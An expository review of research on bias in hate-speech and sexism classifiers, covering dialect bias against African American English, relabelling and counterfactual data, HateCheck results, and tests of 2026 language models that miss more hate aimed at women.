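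The 46.3% figure is uncertain, though. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) splits the corpus the same way and reports only 49 AAE tweets labelled harmless in the Davidson test set. Annotators may also call AAE offensive too readily, as Sap and colleagues suspect, in which case the true false-positive rates are even higher. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) instead controls statistically for grammar, word categories and meaning, and most of the six tools it compares still show bias against AAE expressions.

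Replacing logistic regression with a better model does not remove the gap. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* repeats the test with BERT on two of the corpora. The ratio for sexism was 2.9, higher than with logistic regression, and the ratios for the Davidson corpus were 2.2 for hate and 2.5 for offensive language. The gap in the racism class reversed, with BERT putting 4.9% of black-aligned tweets in it and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Most of the black-aligned tweets it labelled racist contained slurs. The training corpus has hardly any examples of the n-word, so BERT probably learned to associate the word with racism during pre-training. The direction of the gap in a rarely used class can therefore depend on the model as much as on the corpus.

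### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also measured how strongly the estimated probability that a tweet is in AAE correlates with its label. The correlation is 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson corpus, 0.36 for "abusive" in the Founta corpus and 0.17 for "sexism" in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. Xia and colleagues found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set as toxic, compared with 71% in the Founta test set.

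These links could come from the search terms or from the annotators. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) used a statistical model to sort the words of the Founta tweets into 30 topics. Only two topics were closely tied to abuse. One of them, made up of curse words and the n-word, was also strongly tied to AAE. Many of that topic's most typical tweets do not look like attacks on anyone.

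Sap and colleagues isolated the annotators' part by having three groups of crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect and to 30.1% among those told the likely race.

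So annotators label the same text differently when they know more about it. It is less clear that the original labels were wrong, because the two informed groups were also told, with examples, that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and some workers may have just followed those instructions. About three-quarters of the workers were white. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels.

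### Relabelling the corpus

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares training on changed labels with methods that leave the labels alone. The experiments used a large RoBERTa model and the Founta corpus without its spam.

One existing method trains the classifier with a helper model that sees only the dialect of each tweet. The helper accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, so the main classifier is less likely to learn it. The researchers discard the helper after training. Other methods keep only a third of the training data. AFLite drops tweets that very simple classifiers get right, and another filter keeps the tweets that are hardest for RoBERTa to learn.

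To relabel the tweets, the team had the language model GPT-3 rewrite the AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed its label to harmless. This affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. The team checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

| Training data or method | F1 | FPR on AAE tweets | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
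|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 92.3 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Helper model for dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite third | 91.9 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled corpus | 91.6 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling cut the false-positive rate on AAE tweets by a quarter and the gap between black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 points, more than any other method. Training on only the hardest third of the examples reduced false positives almost as much but barely changed the gap between authors. Relabelling also lowered F1, but this is hard to interpret because the test tweets still have the old labels.

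This is good evidence that the labels contribute to the gap, but not that the new labels are correct. The team changed labels only from toxic to harmless and only on AAE tweets, which would tend to reduce flags on AAE whether or not each change was right. A control with 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets relabelled as harmless would have shown how much the translations added. GPT-3 also removed some of the swearing, changing "yo ass" to "you" in one tweet. Zhou and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, warn against using it in practice, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators instead.

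The effect of debiasing the model itself also depends on the corpus. Xia and colleagues trained a network to hide a tweet's dialect from a second network trained to predict it. With the Founta corpus, false positives for "abusive" on AAE test tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. With the Davidson corpus, false positives for "offensive" rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, but these rates were based on only 49 harmless tweets, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) also found that success depended heavily on how the training set was built.

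### Newer tests

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a test close to the original, but with a BERT classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition instead of tweets. On 10,000 tweets in each dialect from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, the average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. The gap is therefore not limited to classifiers trained on tweets. However, Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the objection about missing labels applies here too.

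Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided that problem by writing 20 messages with the same content in both dialects. Of 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 18 called the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. Differences in content cannot explain this gap, although 20 messages is a small sample. Törnberg did not train the models on a labelled corpus, so the result does not show which training data caused the gap. But it suggests that researchers who replace human annotators with language models could build the same dialect bias into their corpora.

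## Gender stereotypes stated politely

Classifiers can miss sexism that is stated politely, just as they can mistake a harmless tweet for abuse because of its dialect. "Women should be cherished and protected by men" sounds friendly and contains no insult, but many people would call it sexist. A classifier that relies on rude words will miss it. One that relies on gender words may flag it, but would probably also flag "women should be paid as much as men".

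The sentence expresses an idea from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologists Glick and Fiske published in 1996. They distinguish hostile sexism, which is openly negative about women, from benevolent sexism, which praises women as pure or caring but implies that they are weak. As *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, benevolent attitudes feel positive to the people who hold them, yet the same people tend to hold hostile ones too. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, pair the two forms by theme:

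| Theme | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Women need male authority | Men should look after women and shield them |
| Differences between the sexes | Men are more competent in public life | Women are purer and more caring |
| Relationships | Women use sex to manipulate men | A man is incomplete without a woman's love |

### Questionnaire statements as a probe

In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested sexism classifiers with statements from such questionnaires. They collected 941 statements from 29 questionnaires published between 1936 and 2015, then dropped 177, such as repeats and statements about one country or religion. Of the remaining 764, 536 are sexist, such as "Men are better leaders than women", and 228 are egalitarian. Psychologists had worded these statements neutrally and already checked what agreement with them measures. But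 the statements sound little like social media posts, and some are decades old.

The team also used tweets from several sources. Because the sources defined sexism differently, five crowdworkers relabelled each text in a sample under a common codebook. It lists four kinds of sexist content: rules for how women or men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, defences of inequality, and denials of inequality or rejections of feminism. The workers separately rated the phrasing as a sexist insult, otherwise rude, or civil. A text counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist, so the sentence about protecting women counts and "Are you fucking stupid?" does not. Counting rejections of feminism is debatable, since a person can criticise a political movement without thinking less of women.

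| Source | Texts relabelled | Sexist under the codebook | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets collected as benevolent sexism (Jha and Mamidi, 2017) | 678 | 183 (27%) | 396 |
| Tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled sexist | 678 | 278 (41%) | 567 |
| Tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled "neither" | 678 | 8 (1%) | 21 |
| Tweets with the phrase "call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 (60%) | 1,134 |
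| Questionnaire statements | 764 | 536 (70%) | 129 |

The workers did not see the words "call me sexist, but", because in a trial they tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist.

The workers decided that most of the tweets earlier researchers had called sexist were not sexist. Some were personal attacks on Kat, from the cooking show, that were unrelated to her sex. The workers may also have overlooked some benevolent sexism, which would fit the evidence that annotators' own stereotypes affect their labels. Their majority label matched the questionnaires for 97% of the statements, but most of the 21 exceptions expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

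### Small edits that remove the sexism

Samory and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to make the sexist texts harmless while changing as little as possible. For example, a claim that women are usually less smart than men could become a claim that they are equally smart or usually less tall. Other workers checked the results, and the team discarded the 2.3% that still seemed sexist.

These edits complement Park and colleagues' gender templates, which change only the gender word. Many of the edits keep the gender word and change the claim, so a classifier that reacts only to "women" will score both versions about the same and misclassify one of them.

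The team built three training corpora: the tweets from the two older studies, the "call me sexist" tweets, and a mixture of all the sources. Each corpus had an original and an edited version of the same size, both with equal numbers of sexist and harmless texts. In the edited version, edited sentences replaced half of the harmless texts and so made up a quarter of the corpus. The test sets also came in two versions, but in the edited ones every harmless text was an edited sentence.

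On each corpus, the researchers trained BERT, a CNN and a logistic regression on single words. They compared these with two baselines. One flagged every text containing a word that is gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". The other used the toxicity score from Perspective, Jigsaw's online service for rating comments, with the threshold that worked best on the training data.

### Toxicity scores did worse than a list of gender words

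Even with a tuned threshold, the toxicity scores had the worst results on all the social media data. Sexist tweets from the benevolent set scored higher than harmless tweets from the same set, but lower than harmless tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection, where people were angrier in general. No single threshold could therefore separate sexist from harmless tweets in both sets.

Without any training, the list of gender words reached a surprisingly high macro-F1 of 73% on the tweets from the two older studies with their original labels. A classifier could therefore come close to a respectable score on that collection just by detecting whether a tweet mentioned women or men.

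The edited sentences exposed this shortcut. A logistic regression trained on the original version of the older tweets had a macro-F1 of about 90% on original test tweets and below 70% on edited ones. The sexist half of both tests contained the same kind of text, so most of the extra errors must be false positives. If the classifier found 90% of the sexist texts both times, a macro-F1 of 70% means it wrongly flagged about 48% of the edited sentences, compared with about 10% of the original harmless tweets.

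The questionnaire statements were even harder to classify. A logistic regression trained on the older tweets with their original labels had a macro-F1 of 42% on them. With equal classes, random guessing would give about 50% and labeling everything harmless would give 33%. The best result with mixed training data was 63%, from BERT trained on the edited mixture. Even a classifier trained on other questionnaire statements reached only 72%, so part of the difficulty lies in the statements themselves, not just in their unfamiliar style. A classifier trained only on social media might do worse than 63%, because the mixture included questionnaire statements, although Samory and colleagues describe the result as out-of-domain.

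### What training on edited sentences repaired

Classifiers trained on the edited versions did as well or better on the edited tests, and they did not get worse on the original ones. They also found between 1% and 10% more of the original sexist texts, depending on the dataset, and were better at telling sexist insults from other rudeness. These are the words with the largest weights in the logistic regression for the older tweets:

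| Training corpus | Strongest signs of sexism | Strongest signs of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "sexist", "girl", "rt", "man", "not" | "love", "people", "kat", "happy", "without" |
| Edited | "sexist", "girl", "women", "man", "girls" | "people", "kid", "person", "love", "racist" |

The words "rt", "not" and "kat" in the original list are traces of how Waseem and Hovy collected their tweets. In their own classifier, "kat" was a sign of sexism, but it became a sign of harmlessness after the crowdworkers relabelled many of the attacks on Kat as merely rude.

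All three words dropped out of the top five after training on edited sentences, which is an improvement. But four of the five strongest signs of sexism were now ordinary gender words. The words on the harmless side suggest that this happened because crowdworkers could often remove the sexism by replacing "women" or "girl" with "people", "person" or "kid". If "women can't drive" becomes "people can't drive", the two sentences differ only in their first word, so the classifier learns to treat "women" as a sign of sexism.

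In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found the drawback of this. They tested the classifiers on 2,224 tweets from an earlier edition of the EXIST competition. All the tweets contained gender words, and nearly half were harmless.

| Classifier and training data | FPR | FNR | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 16% | 64% | 57 |
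| BERT, with edited sentences | 37% | 33% | 65 |
| Logistic regression, original | 19% | 71% | 51 |
| Logistic regression, with edited sentences | 29% | 56% | 56 |

After training on edited sentences, BERT missed about half as much sexism but wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless tweets. Even so, it became somewhat better at telling the two apart, as the gap between the share of sexist tweets and the share of harmless tweets it flagged grew from 20 to 30 percentage points. Website operators who care most about not deleting women's harmless posts might prefer the classifier trained on the original data, despite its lower macro-F1.

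The sexism data also had edited versions only for the harmless class, as *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) notes. Nobody had edited harmless sentences about women to make them sexist, or made sexist sentences harmless under a rule that the gender word had to stay. Sen and colleagues recommend mixing edits that change gender words with other kinds, such as adding "not". Models trained only on edits to gender words produced the most false positives on a separate set of test sentences.

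### Two kinds of label, two kinds of error

Like Dixon and colleagues, Perspective defines a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave a discussion. A polite stereotype often does not meet that definition, so a low score may be correct for toxicity but a false negative for sexism. Better training on the same labels would not fix this. Training on a corpus of insults to women can produce false positives instead if the harmless texts in it rarely mention women. The classifier can then do well on that corpus by flagging gender words, but it wrongly flags sentences that have been edited to be harmless and still contain those words.

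The evidence for the second error is stronger. Samory and colleagues ran the same code on original and edited versions of a corpus, so differences between those classifiers come from the training data. Perspective used a different model from the other classifiers, and Jigsaw had trained it on comments rather than tweets, so its labels may not be the only cause of its poor results. Separating the causes would require training one model on toxicity labels and another of the same type on sexism labels, then testing both on polite stereotypes. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) comes closer to this design, with comments that include stereotypes.

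Liu (2024), in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*, suggests scoring stereotypes instead of toxicity. Two annotators picked the most and least stereotypical sentences from groups of four. Liu used 8,799 such choices to give each of 2,976 sentences a score between −1 and 1, then trained language models to predict the scores. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' scores on new sentences.

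Liu then scored Samory and colleagues' texts. In scatter plots, sexist texts tended to have higher stereotype scores than harmless ones, while toxicity scores separated the two groups poorly. This is promising, but Liu gives no error rates. Liu also reports that stereotype scores did not differ significantly among texts with low toxicity, where most polite sexism would be. The model may partly react to words for women and men, since a plain list of such words already worked well on some of this data. Liu could have tested this by scoring the edited sentences separately.

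### General toxicity tools on hostility towards women

A toxicity score can also be low for reasons other than politeness. In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, Strathern and Pfeffer (2022) tested Perspective on tweets to the actress Amber Heard, who had accused the actor Johnny Depp of domestic violence. They used the 5,000 most retweeted tweets that mentioned her account between 2019 and 2021. They labeled 35.6% as containing explicit misogyny, such as insults and threats, and 30.3% as containing only implicit misogyny, such as sarcasm or insinuations about her motives.

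Perspective's average toxicity score was 0.572 for explicit misogyny, 0.493 for implicit misogyny and 0.193 for the other tweets. It thus rarely gave harmless tweets high scores, but it missed many misogynistic ones. The distribution of scores for explicit tweets peaked above 0.7, Google's recommended threshold, whereas scores for implicit tweets were spread almost evenly, with more very low scores than very high ones. A calm, sarcastic tweet thanking Heard for proving that nobody would take male victims seriously scored 0.28.

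The average for implicit misogyny probably overstates Perspective's performance. It equals the unweighted average of the scores for seven types of implicit misogyny, and tweets of those types often also contained open insults. Tweets with only insinuation would likely have a lower average.

The labels are a bigger problem. Strathern and Pfeffer counted support for Depp as a demonstration of male power, and "not a victim, she is the perpetrator" as implicit misogyny. Some of these tweets may be misogynistic, but others may only express a view about who was telling the truth, and a low toxicity score for those is not clearly an error. Tweets accusing a man in a similar case would have helped separate hostility towards women from hostility towards one person.

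Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation*, tested a similar open-source tool, Detoxify, on text from language models trained on two Reddit forums. r/Incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, was a forum for "involuntary celibates", many of whom blamed women for their loneliness. According to earlier research, r/ForeverAlone covers similar topics with less misogyny. The team further trained one copy of a language model on each forum's posts, had each copy complete a standard set of prompts 25 times, and scored the completions. They also checked for terms from a list that researchers had compiled to study misogyny on Reddit.

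| Language model | Worst-case toxicity score | Texts flagged as toxic | Texts with misogynist terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Trained on r/Incels | 35.1% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Trained on r/ForeverAlone | 76.7% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

The r/Incels model had the lowest worst-case toxicity score of the three, but it is hard to believe that it was the least harmful. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that Detoxify cannot meaningfully distinguish the two forums' models, while the word list can. However, Detoxify flagged a larger share of texts from the r/Incels model than from the other two, as expected, so the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of tool. Nobody labelled the generated texts. A word list that catches forum slang would also still miss a polite stereotype in everyday words.

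The Perspective results are now mostly of historical interest. Jigsaw will run the service only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw also retrained the model over the years, so researchers could not count on reproducing the scores from 2020 or 2022.

### Language models and implied misogyny

Newer studies prompt language models to identify sexism without training them on a corpus labelled for the task. This removes one source of shortcuts, but the models can still rely on associations between words.

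*The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could identify which of 13 social dynamics, such as victim blaming, double standards or dismissal of feminism, was expressed in social media posts with implicit misogyny. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini had the best macro-F1 in both languages, 0.134 in English and 0.216 in Italian, compared with 0.077 and 0.072 for random guessing. Models often chose a category because it shared a word with the post. For example, one model labelled "the next girl to reject me" as a rejection of feminism.

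These scores sound worse than they are, because the task was to name the type of misogyny, not to detect it, and human experts agreed only moderately in English and less in Italian. GPT-4o mini correctly explained, in its own words, what 76 of 100 English posts and 62 of 100 Italian posts implied, so it apparently understood many posts that it could not fit into the researchers' categories. The other models were also small, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

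Detection is easier, at least by one measure. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could identify misogynist posts. It caught 96.6% of 2,344 English posts. With English prompts, it caught 77.1% of 1,120 Italian Facebook comments from the comment alone, and 89.1% when the prompt included the headline of the news article the comment was posted under. Some comments are hard to recognise as misogynist without knowing what they are responding to.

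Every post in these tests was misogynist, however, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The tests therefore can't measure false positives, and a model that flags any mention of women could score very well. The explanations suggest this is a real concern. The team found that even when Llama answered correctly, its reasons sometimes relied on words related to the post and missed the point of the joke.

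Adding passages from feminist books to the prompt raised the share of Italian comments caught to 92.3% but lowered the share of English posts caught from 96.6% to 72.3%. The two collections differ in content as well as language, as the English posts contain more slurs and stock jokes and the Italian comments more often refer to people in the news.

Larger models have done better on some kinds of material. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) found that models which process both text and images were competitive with human annotators at identifying subtle sexism in Spanish social media videos. The models struggled when a video showed several types of sexism through images.

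Khursheed and colleagues also found benevolent sexism in speeches from two centuries of British parliamentary debates on women's political rights, even in speeches by supporters of those rights. In 1992, for example, Ian Paisley welcomed a female Speaker of the House of Commons and praised women for a tenderness that some men lack. Two researchers labelled 300 speeches and found sexism in 66. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a speech, it was usually right, with a precision between 0.77 and 0.86, but it missed more than half of the sexism the researchers had found.

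At that precision, Claude wrongly flagged at most about nine of the 234 speeches without sexism, or 4%. The rate is low partly because more than half of the 300 speeches were not about women's political rights, which made them easy to classify. The instructions may also have made Claude cautious, because it had to support every flag with a quotation from the speech. A supporting quotation is harder to find when the sexism lies in an assumption the speaker never states.

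## One test suite for classifiers of 2021 and language models of 2026

Tests of polite sexism are hard to interpret partly because people disagree about which sentences are sexist. HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers, mostly avoids this problem by using short, blunt sentences whose labels almost nobody disputes. Researchers first used it to test classifiers trained on different corpora, and later to test language models that had no such training.

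Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that work on online hate, then chose 29 things a classifier should get right, which they call functions. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats and slurs. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with its intended label, the team dropped the template that produced it. This left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 of them hateful. The paper appeared at a conference in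 2021.

### The same BERT model after training on two corpora

Röttger and colleagues trained BERT once on the Davidson corpus and once on the Founta corpus. In both cases they counted only the "hateful" tweets as positive and merged the offensive, abusive and spam tweets into the harmless class. The two classifiers seemed equally good on their own test sets, with macro-F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. On HateCheck they differed. These are the shares of sentences that each one classified correctly:

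| Function | Sentences | Davidson corpus | Founta corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation ("[identity] are scum") | 140 | 91.4% | 80.7% |
| Hate with a slur | 144 | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral statements ("I live with two [identity]") | 126 | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Positive statements ("I love [identity]") | 189 | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Negated hate ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8% | 12.0% |
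| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| All harmless sentences | 1,165 | 36.0% | 48.5% |

The Davidson classifier found more hate, but it also flagged four out of five neutral statements about a group. Both classifiers handled swearing but failed on negation and on counter-speech, which the next section covers.

The results by group are harder to explain by saying that one classifier simply flags more than the other. Each group has the same 421 sentences, apart from its name:

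| Group | Davidson corpus | Founta corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% |

The Davidson classifier made roughly twice as many errors on sentences about women as on those about any other group. The Founta classifier also did poorly on sentences about women, but it did worst on those about disabled people.

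These figures combine hateful and harmless sentences, so they only set limits on the share of hateful sentences that each classifier missed. Of the 421 sentences per group, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. The Davidson classifier got 274 of the sentences about women wrong. If it wrongly flagged all 96 harmless ones, it missed 178 of the 325 hateful ones, or 55%. If it flagged none of them, it missed 84%. For each of the other groups, it missed at most 40%. The Founta classifier missed between 32% and 62% of the hateful sentences about women.

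A classifier that flagged every sentence would score 77% for each group, and one that flagged nothing would score 23%. The Davidson classifier's scores would make sense if it flagged most sentences about the other six groups and passed most sentences about women, whether hateful or not. Park and colleagues found nearly the reverse with the sexism corpus, which led to sentences about women being flagged too often.

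The merged labels may explain this. The Davidson corpus treats many words used to insult women as offensive rather than hateful, and its definition of hate speech mentions people who use "bitch" when they quote rap lyrics. With the offensive tweets merged into the harmless class, BERT would have learned that such insults are usually not hate. Röttger and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the difference to the training data because the architecture was the same, but they trained only one final classifier per corpus, so some of the smaller differences in the tables could be due to chance.

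### More corpora, and one written to trick classifiers

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) extended this comparison to six corpora in *DefVerify*. They trained two pre-trained models five times on each corpus and tested them on a version of HateCheck without misspellings. They also adjusted the test labels to each corpus's definition of hate, so a classifier did not lose points for ignoring a group outside that definition.

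Even so, most of the classifiers failed on kinds of hate that their corpus's definition includes. Those trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus mostly labelled hate about gender as "neither" and hate about race as "sexist". That corpus has few plain statements of hatred. Only 64 of its tweets contain the word "black", and only two of its tweets that mention trans people are labelled "sexist". The classifiers trained on the Founta corpus recognised hate about gender but also flagged many harmless sentences.

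The researchers also removed the offensive or abusive class from the three corpora that have one, instead of merging it with another class. Accuracy rose on most kinds of hate, and with the Davidson corpus it rose most for sentences that refer to a group explicitly. This fits the explanation that the offensive tweets had taught the classifier to overlook hate. But removing them also raised the share of hate in the Davidson corpus from about 6% to about 26%, which by itself would make a classifier flag more sentences.

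The best of the six corpora was collected differently. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), annotators wrote posts designed to trick a classifier, the researchers trained a new classifier with those posts added, and the annotators then tried to trick that one. The first classifier, trained on existing public corpora, got 60% of HateCheck right. The fourth got 95% right, including 93% of the harmless sentences. A model of this type could therefore learn to avoid most of the errors. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because annotators in one round were told to exploit many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

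Even in this corpus, the word "white" could serve as a shortcut for predicting hate. Of the 1,140 posts containing the word, 746 are hateful, many because they claim white superiority. The labels may all be correct, but they still associate the word with hate. The classifiers trained on the corpus labelled attacks on white people as hate, although its definition of hate excludes them.

### Scores for matched sentences

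A classifier can score one group's sentences lower without changing any labels, as long as the scores stay on the same side of the threshold. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) therefore compared the scores themselves in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*. They took 333 HateCheck templates without slurs, filled each with the seven groups, and subtracted the template's median score from each of its seven scores. Each group's average difference shows how far its name moves a score up or down.

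All five models tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift was an increase of 33.9 percentage points for sentences about Black people. It came from a model trained on the Founta corpus, even though Zhou and colleagues had trained it to reduce bias against African-American English.

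Jin and colleagues then measured how much hate each model found in GPT-HateCheck, a similar suite with more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5:

| Model | Women | Disabled people | Immigrants | Trans people | Gay people | Black people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 59% | 61% | 76% | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| Zhou and colleagues' model | 25% | 23% | 36% | 35% | 81% | 96% | 97% |
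| Perspective ("identity attack" score) | 62% | 55% | 58% | 85% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% | 76% | 81% | 83% | 97% | 94% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 83% | 93% | 79% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The sentences here differ between groups, so some groups may have harder ones. The models also differ in architecture, size and training data. The most useful comparison is between Zhou and colleagues' model and Röttger and colleagues' Founta classifier, which both learned from the Founta corpus. Both did worse on women, disabled people and immigrants than on gay people, Black people and Muslims. The two models have different architectures and were tested on different sentences, so the corpus is a likely cause of the shared weakness. It can't be the only influence, because the newer model was also weak on trans people and the older one was not.

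Perspective's result seems to conflict with Röttger and colleagues' earlier finding that it was about 80% accurate for every group. But HateCheck's sentences are blunt, and a blunt sentence about women may score high enough to stay above the threshold even after a small deduction. Jigsaw may also have changed the model between the two tests.

Jin and colleagues tried subtracting each group's average shift from the scores. With this correction, Perspective found 78% of the hate against women, up from 62%, while its precision fell only from 98% to 95%. The correction requires knowing which group a text is about. It also did little for Zhou and colleagues' model or Llama Guard, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

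### From GPT-3.5 to four models of 2026

Language models can classify HateCheck's sentences from a prompt alone. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) found that GPT-3.5 caught 98% of the hateful sentences, but that sentences about women made up 47.6% of those it missed. This figure must be a share of the errors, although the paper calls it an error rate, because the figures for the seven groups add up to about 100%. The shares are consistent with 63 misses, 30 of them about women. HateCheck has 373 hateful sentences about women, so GPT-3.5 would have missed about 8% of those and 1.5% of the rest.

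*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports a more careful version of this test, run in September 2026 on four models: Hy4 Preview, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It tests for measurement invariance, a term from psychology that means an instrument applies the same standard to every group it measures. A hate-speech classifier with this property should give a sentence the same label whichever group the sentence names.

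The study uses the same 421 templates as the comparison by group above, and measures how much more often a model errs on one group than on the other six. This excess error for group g is

Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h)]

where T is the set of templates, e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t for group g and 0 otherwise, and h runs over the other six groups. Hateful templates give an excess false-negative rate and harmless ones an excess false-positive rate. Here is an invented example with four hateful templates:

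| Template | Groups for which the model misses the hate | Excess error for women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | Women, immigrants | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
| 3 | Immigrants | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |
| 4 | None | 0 |

The average is 1.67/4 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points. This equals the miss rate for women (50%) minus the average for the other groups (8%).

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess false-negative rate for women, in points | 95% interval |
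|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 0.959 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Balanced accuracy, computed here on the whole suite, is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a model classifies correctly. It does not indicate the size of the gap. DeepSeek has the highest balanced accuracy and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy and no clear gap. Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful sentences about women, about a tenth, but this lowered its balanced accuracy by only about 0.6 points because the suite has 2,563 hateful sentences.

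MiniMax largely avoids the weakness, and even Hy4's gap is far smaller than the Davidson classifier's. The study therefore goes too far when it calls the weakness structural on the grounds that it appears in models as different as BERT and those of 2026. The gap persists in some of the newer models, but it may not have the same cause. The four models worked from prompts, and nobody varied their training data, so the results don't show which data, if any, produced it. All four come from providers based in China, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a similar weakness in eight open models, including Google's Gemma 3. Their average AUC was lowest for hate against women, at 0.57, but it was almost the same for hate against Black people, at 0.58, and the texts were not matched across groups.

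### Hate as "personal dislike"

The four models also had to give a short reason for each label. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual. When the sentence named trans people instead, Hy4 described it as aversion to a group and labelled it hate speech. The study found this contrast in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6. It counted a template if the reason for the missed sentence about women treated it as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while the reason for a correctly labelled version mentioned a protected group.

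These counts probably overstate the evidence. Once a model has labelled a sentence harmless, "this is personal" is an obvious justification to generate. Hy4's misses about immigrants show the same contrast in 9 of 15 templates. The study also coded the reasons by searching for phrases, and it counted "toward a woman" as personal but had no equivalent phrase for a Muslim or a gay person. The stated reason also may not be what determined the label.

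One can also defend the models' distinction, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to a group. A threat to murder "that woman" might come from a private quarrel. But this doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", and the models don't apply the distinction consistently. All four labelled some abuse of individuals as hate speech, including "She should be killed", which HateCheck counts as harmless because it doesn't target a group. Yet GLM didn't label "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech.

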